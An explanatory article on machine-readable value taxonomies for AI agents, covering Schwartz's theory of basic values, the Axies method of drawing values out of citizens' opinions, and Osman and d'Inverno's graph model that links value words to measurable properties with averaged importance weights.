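# Shared value taxonomies for AI agents: putting stakeholders' values into machine-readable form

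## What it means to write a value down for a machine

A value taxonomy is a structured list of values, such as fairness, privacy or safety, that breaks general terms down into conditions a computer program can check. AI researchers build these taxonomies so that software acting for different people can take account of what those people care about, and so that programs from different organisations can share one list. Most of the formal work comes from research on multi-agent systems, a field older than today's language models. More recently, developers have tried to attach similar lists to agents that run on language models.

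Sharing a list of values can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others. Two programs can exchange a file and both find the word "fairness" in it, while the people behind them disagree about what fairness requires.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

Suppose a hospital and a patients' charity share a physiotherapy clinic. Each has a scheduling program, and every week the two programs have to divide ten appointments between patients from a northern and a southern district. Staff at both organisations have told their program to be fair. The hospital's staff mean that the patients who have waited longest go first, while the charity's staff mean that both districts get the same number of appointments. Both programs work as their staff intended, but in a week when eight of the ten longest-waiting patients live in the north, the hospital's program proposes eight appointments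 for the north and two for the south, and the charity's proposes five for each.

Fairness is a value, a general standard by which people judge actions and outcomes. The psychologist Schwartz (2022), whose theory many AI researchers use, describes values as beliefs, tied to feeling, that refer to desirable goals, serve as standards and are ranked by importance. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) counts fairness as a value and notes that values apply across situations (honesty, for instance, may matter at work, in sport or among friends), whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations.

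"Goal" has a narrower meaning in computing than in Schwartz's psychology. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) defines a goal as the state of affairs that an agent wants to achieve. Filling all ten appointments by Friday is a goal. Fairness is a value, and it still applies the week after, whether or not the program met the goal. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) likewise distinguishes goals, which are bound to a time, from values, which are long-lasting.

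A preference ranks the options at hand, as when a patient would rather come in the morning than the afternoon. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents that operate web pages, relies on the difference between preferences and values. Some task instructions contained a value, such as frugality, and others contained a preference, such as vegan options. Each preference corresponded to a specific item to select on the page, while the values were designed to leave several actions open.

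A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an action. The clinic, for example, might require two days' notice to move an appointment. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can break a norm, and even gain by it, at the risk of a sanction. Values, in that paper, determine which of several courses of action is preferable. For a self-driving car, the safest route may also be the slowest, and a list of permitted manoeuvres does not determine whether safety or speed should come first.

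Research on AI often blurs values and preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Most of the papers never define values and use preferences in their place. So few defined values that Smart and colleagues added a question about definitions to their scoring sheet after a first reading. Their sample leans toward preferences because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, a method that relies on preferences. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed a broader set of 172 papers and describe a similar problem. They write that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, so developers have to interpret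 the words themselves and may do so inconsistently. The hospital and the charity also have to interpret such words themselves.

### Stakeholders, agents and agent frameworks

A stakeholder is a person or group that uses a system, runs it or is affected by it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, list six groups whose values a designer might consider: direct users, the people who decide to deploy the system, the people its decisions affect, the majority population, vulnerable groups, and policymakers. At the clinic, these would include patients, managers, and people who need physiotherapy but never get onto the waiting list.

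An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, often on behalf of a stakeholder. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes along with people, acting in a common setting. The two schedulers form one as soon as they divide the same ten appointments. Tzeng and Dignum consider multi-agent systems the right setting for studying values, because people's values differ and often conflict, and aligning one agent with one person does not resolve the conflict. In their example of land-use planning, planners, developers, advocacy groups and residents state their values, negotiate, and get a revised plan.

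The term "agent framework" has two uses. In the older use, it means a formal model or programming environment in which a developer writes out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. The best-known pattern is the belief-desire-intention model. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) describes this model as using propositions to represent the state of the world, the goals, and the actions that change the state. A clinic scheduler built this way would store the belief that patient 14 has waited nine weeks, the goal of filling ten appointments, and a plan for contacting patients. In the current use, an agent framework is software that runs a language model as an agent. It sends the model a task in ordinary prose, then carries out the model's requests to use tools such as a calendar and returns the results until the task ends.

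The difference is large for values. In the older kind of framework, the program can do nothing with "be fair" until somebody supplies a condition to evaluate. With a language model, anyone can type only that phrase and the agent will run. Its choices are presumably shaped by some notion of fairness that nobody has written down.

### Four things that two agents can share

A taxonomy arranges terms from general to specific. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) proposed a taxonomy of values in the form of a graph that leads from value words to properties a program can test. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations that lets different programs interpret data the same way. For example, it might record that every appointment has one patient and one date. Grounding is the rule that determines how far an action or outcome satisfies a value. Importance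 is the weight or rank that a person, group or agent gives the value.

Grounding a value, which means choosing how to measure it, is easy to confuse with deciding how important it is. An example from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. A driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway. Efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel use, both as negative numbers, so that higher is better. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The importance of each value is expressed as a weight. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the driver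 takes the motorway. If efficiency counts three times as much, the totals become −7.4 and −7.5, so the driver takes the city route. Two drivers with these different weights would choose different routes even though they measure efficiency and sustainability in the same way.

Two agents, then, can have any of the following in common, and each can exist without the one below it.

| What the agents share | What this achieves at the clinic | What can still differ |
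|---|---|---|
| File format | Each program reads the other's file without error | The values on the two lists |
| Labels | Both lists contain the word "fairness" | The condition that counts as fair |
| Grounding | Both programs give the same division of appointments the same score for fairness | How much fairness counts against, say, seeing the same therapist every time |
| Importance | Both programs weigh fairness against the other values in the same way | The goals, information and norms of each agent |

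Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, observes that AI research has usually specified values as labels with no formal meaning, and that where formal meanings do exist, there are many. For income inequality alone, economists have the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many more. Osman and d'Inverno ran into this problem with users of uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers wanted fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supports older people could not use that definition, because the older people ask for help and mostly do not volunteer. For this community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

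A fuller verbal definition does not always help. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. Two people appeal to the same abstract value, the good of the community, but one defends the factory and the other opposes it because of the pollution.

Some fields may come closer to a common grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume one in their method but concede that it need not hold in general. They suggest medicine as an area where society has in effect settled the meaning of values such as patient autonomy. That seems a little optimistic. Osman reports a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona where any agreement among the doctors was not already in a form that a program could use. The doctors mark, case by case, whether an action promotes or demotes each of four bioethical principles, including autonomy, so that an algorithm can search for formulas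 that fit their judgements.

Importance means little to an agent that lacks the grounding underneath it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weights depend on units of measurement, as their own numbers show. If the unit of time is halved, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the weights of two and one now favour the city route, by −9.2 to −9.6, although nobody's priorities have changed. An agent that receives another agent's weights without the measurements behind them may therefore copy the weights exactly and still make the opposite choice.

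### Writing values down or learning from choices

Tzeng and Dignum call a representation of values explicit when designers translate the values into a structure such as logical rules or a utility function (a formula that gives each outcome a score). Much AI research instead takes the implicit approach, which leaves values unmodelled and relies on patterns in data.

The first argument for making values explicit is that people can then inspect them. Anyone can read a rule that doctors may not pass on medical records without the patient's consent, and Tzeng and Dignum credit such rules with transparency and consistent results. According to *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022), when norms exist only inside an agent, outsiders can discern them only through its behaviour. Inspection is useful because definitions can be wrong. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a version of uHelp that measures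 give and take by how often a member is picked to help. The app then bars some members from asking for help even though they volunteer repeatedly, because nobody picks them. Once people can see the rule, they can easily fix it by counting offers as well.

People can also dispute an explicit definition and reuse it elsewhere. In Osman and d'Inverno's worked example, the older people's community takes over the existing taxonomy, sets the importance of give and take to zero and adds its own condition about workload. The single mothers then see the new condition, like it and adopt it too. Osman and d'Inverno admit that a machine could check behaviour using the testable properties alone. The general words are there to help people find those properties and argue about them.

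Defenders of explicit values acknowledge that they are hard to specify. Osman and d'Inverno write that stating values takes significant human effort and that stakeholders usually find it hard to give an importance for every item. Engineers also have to define conditions for the words that stakeholders discuss. According to Tzeng and Dignum, rules need an exhaustive list of circumstances and a priority fixed in advance for every conflict. Utility functions handle trade-offs better but still run into exceptions, some of which play out over time. For example, a committed cyclist might drive to work in a storm and make up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend.

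The case for learning values starts from those difficulties. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) drew an analogy with machine translation and suggested that statistical algorithms might learn human values more successfully than people could state them as rules. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) reported safety researchers' reasoning that, because human values are rich, complex and often contradictory, a system that begins uncertain about them and learns from people's choices is less likely to pursue a badly specified goal. In a common version of the method, people compare two outputs of a model and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function, a numerical score that predicts those picks, and then train the model to score highly, without anyone having to define a value such as fairness.

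*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) challenges the premise about complexity. It argues that values explain one another, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can infer others. For example, someone who values a flu vaccination probably does so because they value health. If so, writing values down is more feasible than advocates of learning suppose, although a system that learns values could use the same structure.

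Advocates of learning also acknowledge problems with it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* described a circular dependency, in which learning human values requires powerful AI and making powerful AI ethical requires knowledge of human values. A more persistent problem is that choices underdetermine values, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge of the methods they build on. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) studied simulated players of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and notes that different priorities among values and norms can lead to the same behaviour. The clinic has the same problem. In any week when five of the ten longest-waiting patients come from each district, the hospital's rule and the charity's rule give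 identical results, so a learner couldn't tell from such weeks alone which rule was used.

Even a perfect record of someone's choices leaves out the reasons for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, a ranking that looks the same whether it came from ambition or social pressure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of values, meaning the detail that makes a value more than a position in a ranking. Losing the reasons is a serious problem when two groups have to reach agreement, because opposite rankings alone give them nothing to discuss.

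Many systems now mix the two approaches. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the labels as given, learn the grounding from experts' comparisons, and then estimate each agent's weights from its choices. This produces an explicit model that nobody had to write by hand, but the model is valid only to the extent that the agents understand the labels the same way. Developers of language models mix the approaches differently, by writing principles and instructions in ordinary prose. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text" and object that the text doesn't specify what a value is or how it is structured. In the table's terms, the label is explicit but the grounding stays implicit in the model. They propose structured "thick models of value" instead, and list among the drawbacks that these are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

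## Which values go on the list: universal inventories and stakeholders' own terms

Designers of AI agents have to choose a list of values before they can define or weigh them. Some take a ready-made list from psychology, such as Schwartz's, and others collect terms from the people the system will affect. Agents built on the same psychological list start with the same labels. Lists collected in different places may have hardly any words in common, but their terms tend to be closer to what people in each place disagree about.

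### Schwartz's circle

Psychologists surveyed values long before Schwartz. *Psychology and Value* describes the theories of Vernon and Allport, Rokeach, and Schwartz as influential. Rokeach's 1973 survey asked people to rank two lists of eighteen values, one of goals, such as a world at peace, and one of ways of behaving, such as honesty. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz writes that his first survey kept the two lists, but his research found the distinction had no substantive importance. He also replaced ranking with ratings.

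Schwartz treats values as goals that apply across situations, and distinguishes them by the motive behind each. He derived ten broad motives from three things every society has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because groups do not run smoothly unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the ten values into nineteen in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012).

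| Original value | Its goal | In the version with nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | One value |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | One value |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | One value |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
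| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern for equality and justice; nature; tolerance |

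The ten values form a circle in roughly the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, while opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone pursuing their own success is likely to neglect people who need their help, so achievement sits across from benevolence. Schwartz summarises the circle with two axes. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). People can still hold opposed values, but Schwartz observes that they pursue them in different acts, at different times and in different settings.

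Researchers can test the circle by correlating values with a behaviour. The correlations should fall steadily along both sides of the circle, from the value with the most positive correlation to the value with the most negative. Schwartz reports a survey of about 2,850 adults from the Rome region after the Italian election of 2001. Voting for the centre-right correlated most positively with security (0.20) and most negatively with universalism (−0.28). Between these two values, the correlations on one side were 0.10 for conformity, 0.07 for tradition and −0.18 for benevolence. On the other side they fell from 0.14 for power to −0.08 for self-direction, also without a reversal. These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation in voting unexplained, although income, education and age each explained less.

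A small experiment shows why the opposition between values matters for predicting choices. Ninety participants in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner, and could give up a little of their own gain so that the partner got the maximum. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% did so. In each of the other three groups, including the one that rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. An agent that recorded only people's benevolence ratings would therefore have missed the difference between the two groups that rated benevolence high.

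### What the surveys measure

The first of Schwartz's two main questionnaires, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 56 or 57 items, each with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The score for a value is the average of its items. Equality, for example, is one of the items for universalism. Schwartz developed a second questionnaire for children, older people and people whose schooling did not prepare them for such abstract questions. It has 40 short portraits. One describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents who say he is like them score higher on power. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of this second questionnaire.

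Some people give high ratings to everything, and researchers have to correct for this. Suppose one patient at the clinic rates benevolence 7 and power 3, with an average of 5 across the survey, while another rates them 5 and 1, with an average of 3. Once the researcher subtracts each patient's average, both score +2 for benevolence and −2 for power, so they have the same priorities.

To test the circle, researchers use multidimensional scaling, which plots the items as points on a map, close together when people's ratings of them rise and fall together. If the theory is right, the items for each value should occupy one region, and the regions should form a ring in the predicted order. According to Schwartz, samples from 67 nations support this structure. Few lists of values have been tested nearly as much.

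On average, people in different countries also rank values in a surprisingly similar order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. On average, benevolence came first, self-direction and universalism tied for second, and power came last. About 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54 nations ranked the values in much the same order. In 83% of the samples, the order correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall order.

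Some of the 13 samples represent only a small part of their country's population. China's consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's of 249 employed white people in Midrand. The teacher and student samples add countries, but teachers and students have more education than the general public. National averages also hide the differences between individuals, which Schwartz and Bardi emphasise are large. A scheduling program could not use a national average to work out what one patient cares about most, so later methods estimate each person's weights.

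It is harder to establish whether the ten values leave anything out. Researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values they thought the survey lacked. They assigned each new item to one of the ten values in advance, and the items correlated with those values as expected, so Schwartz found no missing motive. He concedes that nobody can test completeness definitively. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because a local value can correlate with universalism and still include a distinction that universalism lacks.

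The 2012 revision illustrates how results can change when values are divided more finely. Schwartz had always regarded the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, and in 1992 he called his own way of dividing it "arbitrary". In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all. A single score for security would have hidden this difference.

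Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries. The analyses supported treating the nineteen as separate values and mostly supported their order on the circle. But these were convenience samples, and nearly two-thirds of the participants were students. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the earlier surveys. Other researchers had found that neighbouring values overlapped so much that they were hard to separate in statistical models, and that items meant to measure one value sometimes measured another as well. In about half of the samples that used the portraits, universalism and benevolence had swapped places. The health item in the older survey was far from security in 45% of 255 samples, which suggests that health means different things in different cultures.

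Schwartz reports that most items have nearly the same meaning across cultures. In these studies, that means an item keeps about the same position relative to the other items wherever people take the survey. Equality can appear next to social justice on every map even when people disagree about which policies treat people equally. The hospital's staff and the charity's staff would probably both score high on universalism, but their answers would not show their dispute over the appointments. The surveys provide common labels, evidence of how the labels relate, and a measure of importance, but they do not provide grounding.

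### Why designers start from Schwartz, and why others object

Schwartz's theory appeals to people who build agents because it has been tested extensively and is already close to a data structure. A program can store a person's priorities as ten or nineteen numbers and look up which values the theory treats as neighbours or opposites. A developer can also write these relations as an ontology. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) list several systems that estimate values from text, starting from Schwartz's survey or another general list. They note that software engineers also typically use existing lists to find out what stakeholders value.

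A good deal of evidence supports the order of the ten values around the circle, but Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances between them may be unequal, and that values facing each other are not necessarily the ones most strongly in conflict. If a developer placed the values at equal steps of 36 degrees and used the angles to calculate how strongly any two conflict, the exact angles would be the developer's own invention.

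The main objection to starting with a general list comes from value-sensitive design, a set of methods for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Some researchers in this field argue that using a ready-made list imposes the list's logic on the case. A researcher who sorts what people say under ten given values will find those ten values. Concerns that fit none of them drop out, and the people affected never get to name what is at stake. Value-sensitive design has its own general list, which critics within the field have faulted for the same reason. They want its users to claim less universality, explain the context each list comes from, and give participants' own voices more room in published studies. They also want researchers to make their own voice visible, because someone chose the words on every list.

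Asking people to name their values has problems too. Schwartz writes that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when a choice sets one cherished value against another. Liscio and colleagues cite research finding that most people do not naturally reflect on their values and need a trigger to do so. Critics of value-sensitive design add that, without an ethical theory, a designer cannot separate stakeholders' moral values from their preferences. For example, a resident who wants to keep the view from the kitchen window may be expressing a value or just a preference. Schwartz's definition suggests asking whether the resident would also defend the views from other people's windows.

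### Drawing values out of opinions

*Axies*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, proposes a method for identifying values from a large collection of opinions about one subject, instead of asking people directly. A small group of annotators reads some of the opinions and infers the values behind them, while software selects what they read next. The resulting list is specific to that subject and gives each value a name, a set of keywords and a sentence on what holding it means there.

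Liscio and colleagues used opinions from exercises in which Dutch citizens advised the government. Participants saw a fixed set of policy options and their effects, chose the options they favoured within the government's constraints, and could explain their choices. The exercise on relaxing Covid-19 measures produced about 60,000 explanations, far too many to annotate.

In the first stage, each annotator works alone. A language model turns each opinion into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software also makes a vector for each value by adding the vectors of its name and keywords and scaling the sum to length one. It then shows the annotator the opinion farthest from everything the group has seen and from the values this annotator has named. For example, if one unread opinion is at a distance of 0.2 from its nearest match and another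 is at 0.7, the annotator gets the second, because it is more likely to contain something new. After reading it, the annotator can add a value, change an existing one or move on. Liscio and colleagues advise annotators to stop when several new opinions in a row have changed nothing.

In the second stage, the annotators merge their lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and the annotators discuss whether the two are the same idea. If an annotator forgets why they added a value, the software can retrieve the opinions that prompted it.

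This partly meets the objection from value-sensitive design, since the list comes from what citizens wrote. But the citizens do not choose the labels. Liscio and colleagues ask annotators to look for values that an opinion may only imply, so the list still depends on the annotators' interpretation. The choice of policy options also affects the list, because people mostly explain their views on the options in front of them.

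Liscio and colleagues compared these lists with Schwartz's in three experiments with 80 people in total. First, two groups of three annotators each drew up one list for Covid-19 measures and another for sustainable energy policy. Then two policy experts judged how specific the Axies values and Schwartz's values were to each subject. Finally, 72 crowd workers rated how easy the values were to understand and used them to label opinions. Liscio and colleagues used the labels to compare how often the workers applied Axies and Schwartz values and how much they agreed with one another, and to check whether the two groups' lists matched.

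Liscio and colleagues concluded that the Axies values were more specific to their topics and better suited to labelling opinions, and that the lists did not depend on who had drawn them up. They also found relationships between the Axies values and Schwartz's. The first conclusion is unsurprising, because a list made from opinions on energy should fit energy better than one meant for the whole of life. The labelling result is more useful to a designer, because an agent that has to recognise values in what people write needs labels that people can apply. The evidence that the lists do not depend on their makers comes from only two groups per topic, both using the same software. Participants in the three experiments did not have to use either list to settle a dispute.

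### Both lists on a local energy plan

On the subject of green energy, Liscio and colleagues expect residents to find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. They also expect the first choice to be more informative for decision makers. That seems right for a town deciding whether to allow wind turbines on a nearby ridge, because a strong general preference for security does not indicate whether to build there.

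The table shows how four invented opinions might appear on a local list and on Schwartz's list of nineteen.

| Resident's opinion | Local value | Schwartz's value |
|---|---|---|
| The country should stop relying on imported gas | Energy independence | Security (societal) |
| My street should own its power and answer to no supplier | Energy independence | Self-direction (action) |
| The ridge should stay as it is | Landscape preservation | Universalism (nature) |
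| The town should burn less gas | Lower emissions | Universalism (nature) |

Schwartz's list groups the last two residents together, although one opposes the turbines and the other probably supports them. The older survey measures concern for nature with items on both protecting the environment and the beauty of the natural world, so the grouping is not just a result of careless sorting. A turbine on a ridge brings those two concerns into conflict. A council that saw only a high score for nature would learn that residents care about it but miss the conflict it has to resolve.

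The local list has the opposite fault, because it hides a difference between the first two residents. Both want energy independence, but one wants a secure national supply and the other wants local control. Schwartz's circle puts the values behind these aims, security and self-direction, on opposite sides. The two residents may agree on the turbines and then disagree when a national company offers to run them, and Schwartz's list can help the council anticipate this.

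Neither list is complete. If the consultation offered only turbines or no turbines, few people will have written about insulating houses or who should receive the income, so a list drawn from their opinions may leave those concerns out. Residents who wrote nothing have no influence on that list. Going through Schwartz's list would prompt the council to look for concerns about equality or tradition, but would not show what form those concerns take in the town.

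The most information can be lost when one list is converted into the other. Suppose a regional planning program receives only Schwartz's labels from this town and its neighbour, and both report a high score for universalism (nature). In the first town the score comes mainly from people who want to protect the ridge, and in the second from people who want lower emissions. The towns will appear to agree, and the program cannot recover the local values from the scores. Local labels alone would not be enough either, since the neighbouring town may call energy independence "self-sufficiency". A shared record could keep the local label, attach Schwartz's value to each opinion rather than to the label as a whole, and store the opinion itself. This would preserve the different motives of the two supporters of energy independence, and a planner could read what the residents of the ridge had written.

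## A value taxonomy as a graph, from general word to measurable property

Schwartz's list and a town's own list name values but give a program nothing to measure, so Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomy links the words to properties that a program can test.

### An earlier hierarchy for designers

Designers had a similar tool before AI researchers did. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) describes the values hierarchy, which he proposed in 2013 to get from a value to the details of a product. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In architecture, for example, the value of beauty might lead to the norm that a building should follow the classical tradition, and that norm to requirements for the building. A designer can also work upwards by asking what a requirement is for, which can reveal a value that nobody had stated.

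Van de Poel separates two steps in moving from a general value towards a measurable property. Conceptualisation clarifies what the value means in general, and specification works out what it requires of a particular product. He finds at least three conceptions of privacy in the moral and legal literature and applies each to a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users can decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. On the third conception, privacy depends on the setting, since most people are happy for their doctor, but not their employer, to see their medical data. The developers then have to establish such norms beforehand and build them into the app.

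The hierarchy helps people during design. Osman and d'Inverno needed a stricter definition because they wanted a structure that a program could evaluate while a system is running.

### The definition

They define a value taxonomy as V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of edges between them, and I is a function that assigns importance to nodes. The graph must be directed and acyclic. Each edge runs from a more general node (the parent) to a more specific one (the child), and no path along the edges leads back to its start, so a value can never be a more specific version of itself.

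The graph has two kinds of node. A label node contains a word for a value, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node contains a condition that a program can check in a given state of the world, for instance that a member of a mutual-aid group has offered help more often than they have asked for it. The function I assigns an importance to each node or marks its importance as undefined.

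In a tree, every node except the top one has exactly one parent. Osman and d'Inverno allow several, because one idea can be a more specific form of more than one general value. Their example is equal treatment, which belongs under both social justice and equality. *Cost-Effective Conceptual Design Using Taxonomies* (2015) gives a similar reason for using graphs instead of trees: in schema.org, a taxonomy of concepts for describing things on the web, a hospital is both a place and an organisation. A tree would need two hospital nodes, and someone could correct one and forget the other.

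Property nodes can only be leaves, with no children. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) give the reasons in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, a longer paper on the same model. A concrete condition can hardly be more general than a value word. It could be more general than another condition, but then the software would have to check that the first covers the second. If properties could appear at any level, designers would also have to decide whether those near the top should count for more than those near the bottom. Osman and d'Inverno treat the restriction as a simplification that later work may relax. Labels can also be leaves when nobody has yet worked out how to measure them.

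The definition lets engineers write properties in any formal language, including logics of permission and obligation, so a property can test an action itself (whether somebody lied, for example) as well as its results. They can also choose the scale of importance. Osman and d'Inverno use numbers from −1 (the holder opposes the value) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance), but they also accept a simple ranking. Three doctors at Hospital del Mar gave them a ranking with justice first, then avoiding harm, then patients' autonomy, then doing good.

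A program that needs numbers has to convert such a ranking, and different sets of numbers fit the same ranking. It could become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, or 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Autonomy is twice as important as doing good in the first set and eight times as important in the second. Two agents could therefore start from the doctors' ranking, both follow the definition, and still make different trade-offs.

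### Why a parent's importance is an average

Stakeholders seldom give an importance for every node, so a program has to work out the rest. Osman and d'Inverno require the result to be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance must aggregate its children's. For example, if everything under fairness is unimportant to a community, fairness cannot be very important to it either.

The aggregation of the children's importance into the parent's is meant to meet three conditions. Symmetry means that the order of the children makes no difference. Idempotence means that if all the children have the same importance, the parent has that importance too. Monotonicity means that raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. Adding up the children would break idempotence, since three children at 0.5 would give their parent 1.5.

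Idempotence and monotonicity keep the parent's importance between those of its least and most important children. Suppose the children have importances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If all three were at 0.9, the parent would be at 0.9 by idempotence. By monotonicity, lowering two of them to 0.2 and 0.6 cannot raise the parent, so it is at most 0.9. Starting with all three at 0.2 and raising two of them shows in the same way that the parent is at least 0.2. Osman and d'Inverno cite a mathematical result that an aggregation of this kind, if it is also symmetric and monotonic, belongs to the family of averaging operators.

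Functions as different as the median and the maximum across a node's children meet all three conditions. Osman and d'Inverno choose the ordinary mean, and point out that Schwartz also averages the items that make up each of his values.

Taking the mean can change a parent's score even when nobody's priorities have changed. A parent with one child at 0.9 and another at 0 gets 0.45, but if someone removes the second child because it is irrelevant, the parent rises to 0.9. Taking the largest child's score would give 0.9 in both cases. But then a value with one important child and nine unimportant ones would rank as high as a value with ten important children, which also seems wrong.

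Osman and d'Inverno's algorithm fills in missing numbers for both parents and children. If all of a parent's children have numbers, it gives the parent their mean. If the parent and all but one of its children have numbers, it gives the last child the number that makes the children's mean equal the parent's number. That result can exceed the scale's maximum of 1. For example, if a stakeholder rates a parent at 0.9 and one of its two children at 0.2, the other child gets 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6. The algorithm stops with an error when the numbers for a parent and all its children are inconsistent, but the published steps include no check for a result above 1.

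### One graph for two communities

Fairness meant balanced give and take in the uHelp community of single mothers, and an even workload for volunteers in the one supporting older people. Osman and d'Inverno put both meanings into one graph with fairness at the top. The table shows what is below it.

| Label under fairness | Narrower label | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | p1: a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help |
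| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | p2: a member's requests are in proportion to the times others chose them to help |
| Fair treatment | Balanced division of labour | p3: tasks are spread evenly among volunteers |
| Fair treatment | Fitting reward | None yet |

The first two rows come from the mothers' understanding of fairness, which Osman and d'Inverno learned about from an association of single-parent families in Barcelona. The third came with the older people's group. Osman and d'Inverno added the last row themselves for illustration, on the idea that more demanding tasks deserve more in return.

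This general taxonomy grows whenever a new community needs a label or property that is missing from it. Each community gets a context-based taxonomy, which has the same nodes and edges but its own importance function. A community that doesn't need a node sets its importance to zero, and the node stays available to other communities. In the example, the older people's group gives p1 and p2 an importance of 0 and p3 an importance of 0.9. The mothers settle on 0.8 for p1, 0 for p2 and 0.7 for p3. Osman and d'Inverno made up these numbers to show how the model works, so they are not evidence of what either community thinks.

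It is hard to say how important fairness is to each community, because Osman and d'Inverno's two accounts of the calculation give different results. For the older people's group, they write that the upper nodes inherit the importance of the one property that still matters, which would give fairness an importance of 0.9. But the procedure in their longer paper averages over the whole graph before hiding the irrelevant branches to make the picture easier to read. The average then includes reciprocity as a zero, which lowers the importance of fairness to 0.45.

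| | Older people's group | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity (mean of p1 and p2) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fair treatment | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fairness, averaged over the whole graph | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Fairness, with irrelevant nodes removed first | 0.9 | 0.75 |

By the first method, the mothers care more about fairness than the older people's group does, but by the second they care less. To compare the two communities' fairness figures, an agent would also need to know which method each community had used.

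Leaving p1 and p2 blank would be worse than entering zeros. The algorithm treats a blank as missing information and fills it in from the neighbouring nodes. It would use the 0.9 for fair treatment to estimate fairness at 0.9, then pass that value down to reciprocity and on to p1 and p2. The group would end up with a high importance for the idea it had rejected.

The hospital and the charity from the clinic example could share a graph in the same way. Fairness would have one property for giving appointments to the patients who have waited longest and another for giving both districts the same number. The hospital would weight these properties 1 and 0, and the charity 0 and 1. Their programs would score any division of appointments the same way on each property and differ only in the weights. This makes the dispute easier to state and perhaps to negotiate. It also makes the dispute look milder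 than it is, because different weights suggest different priorities, when each organisation may think the other has misunderstood what fairness is.

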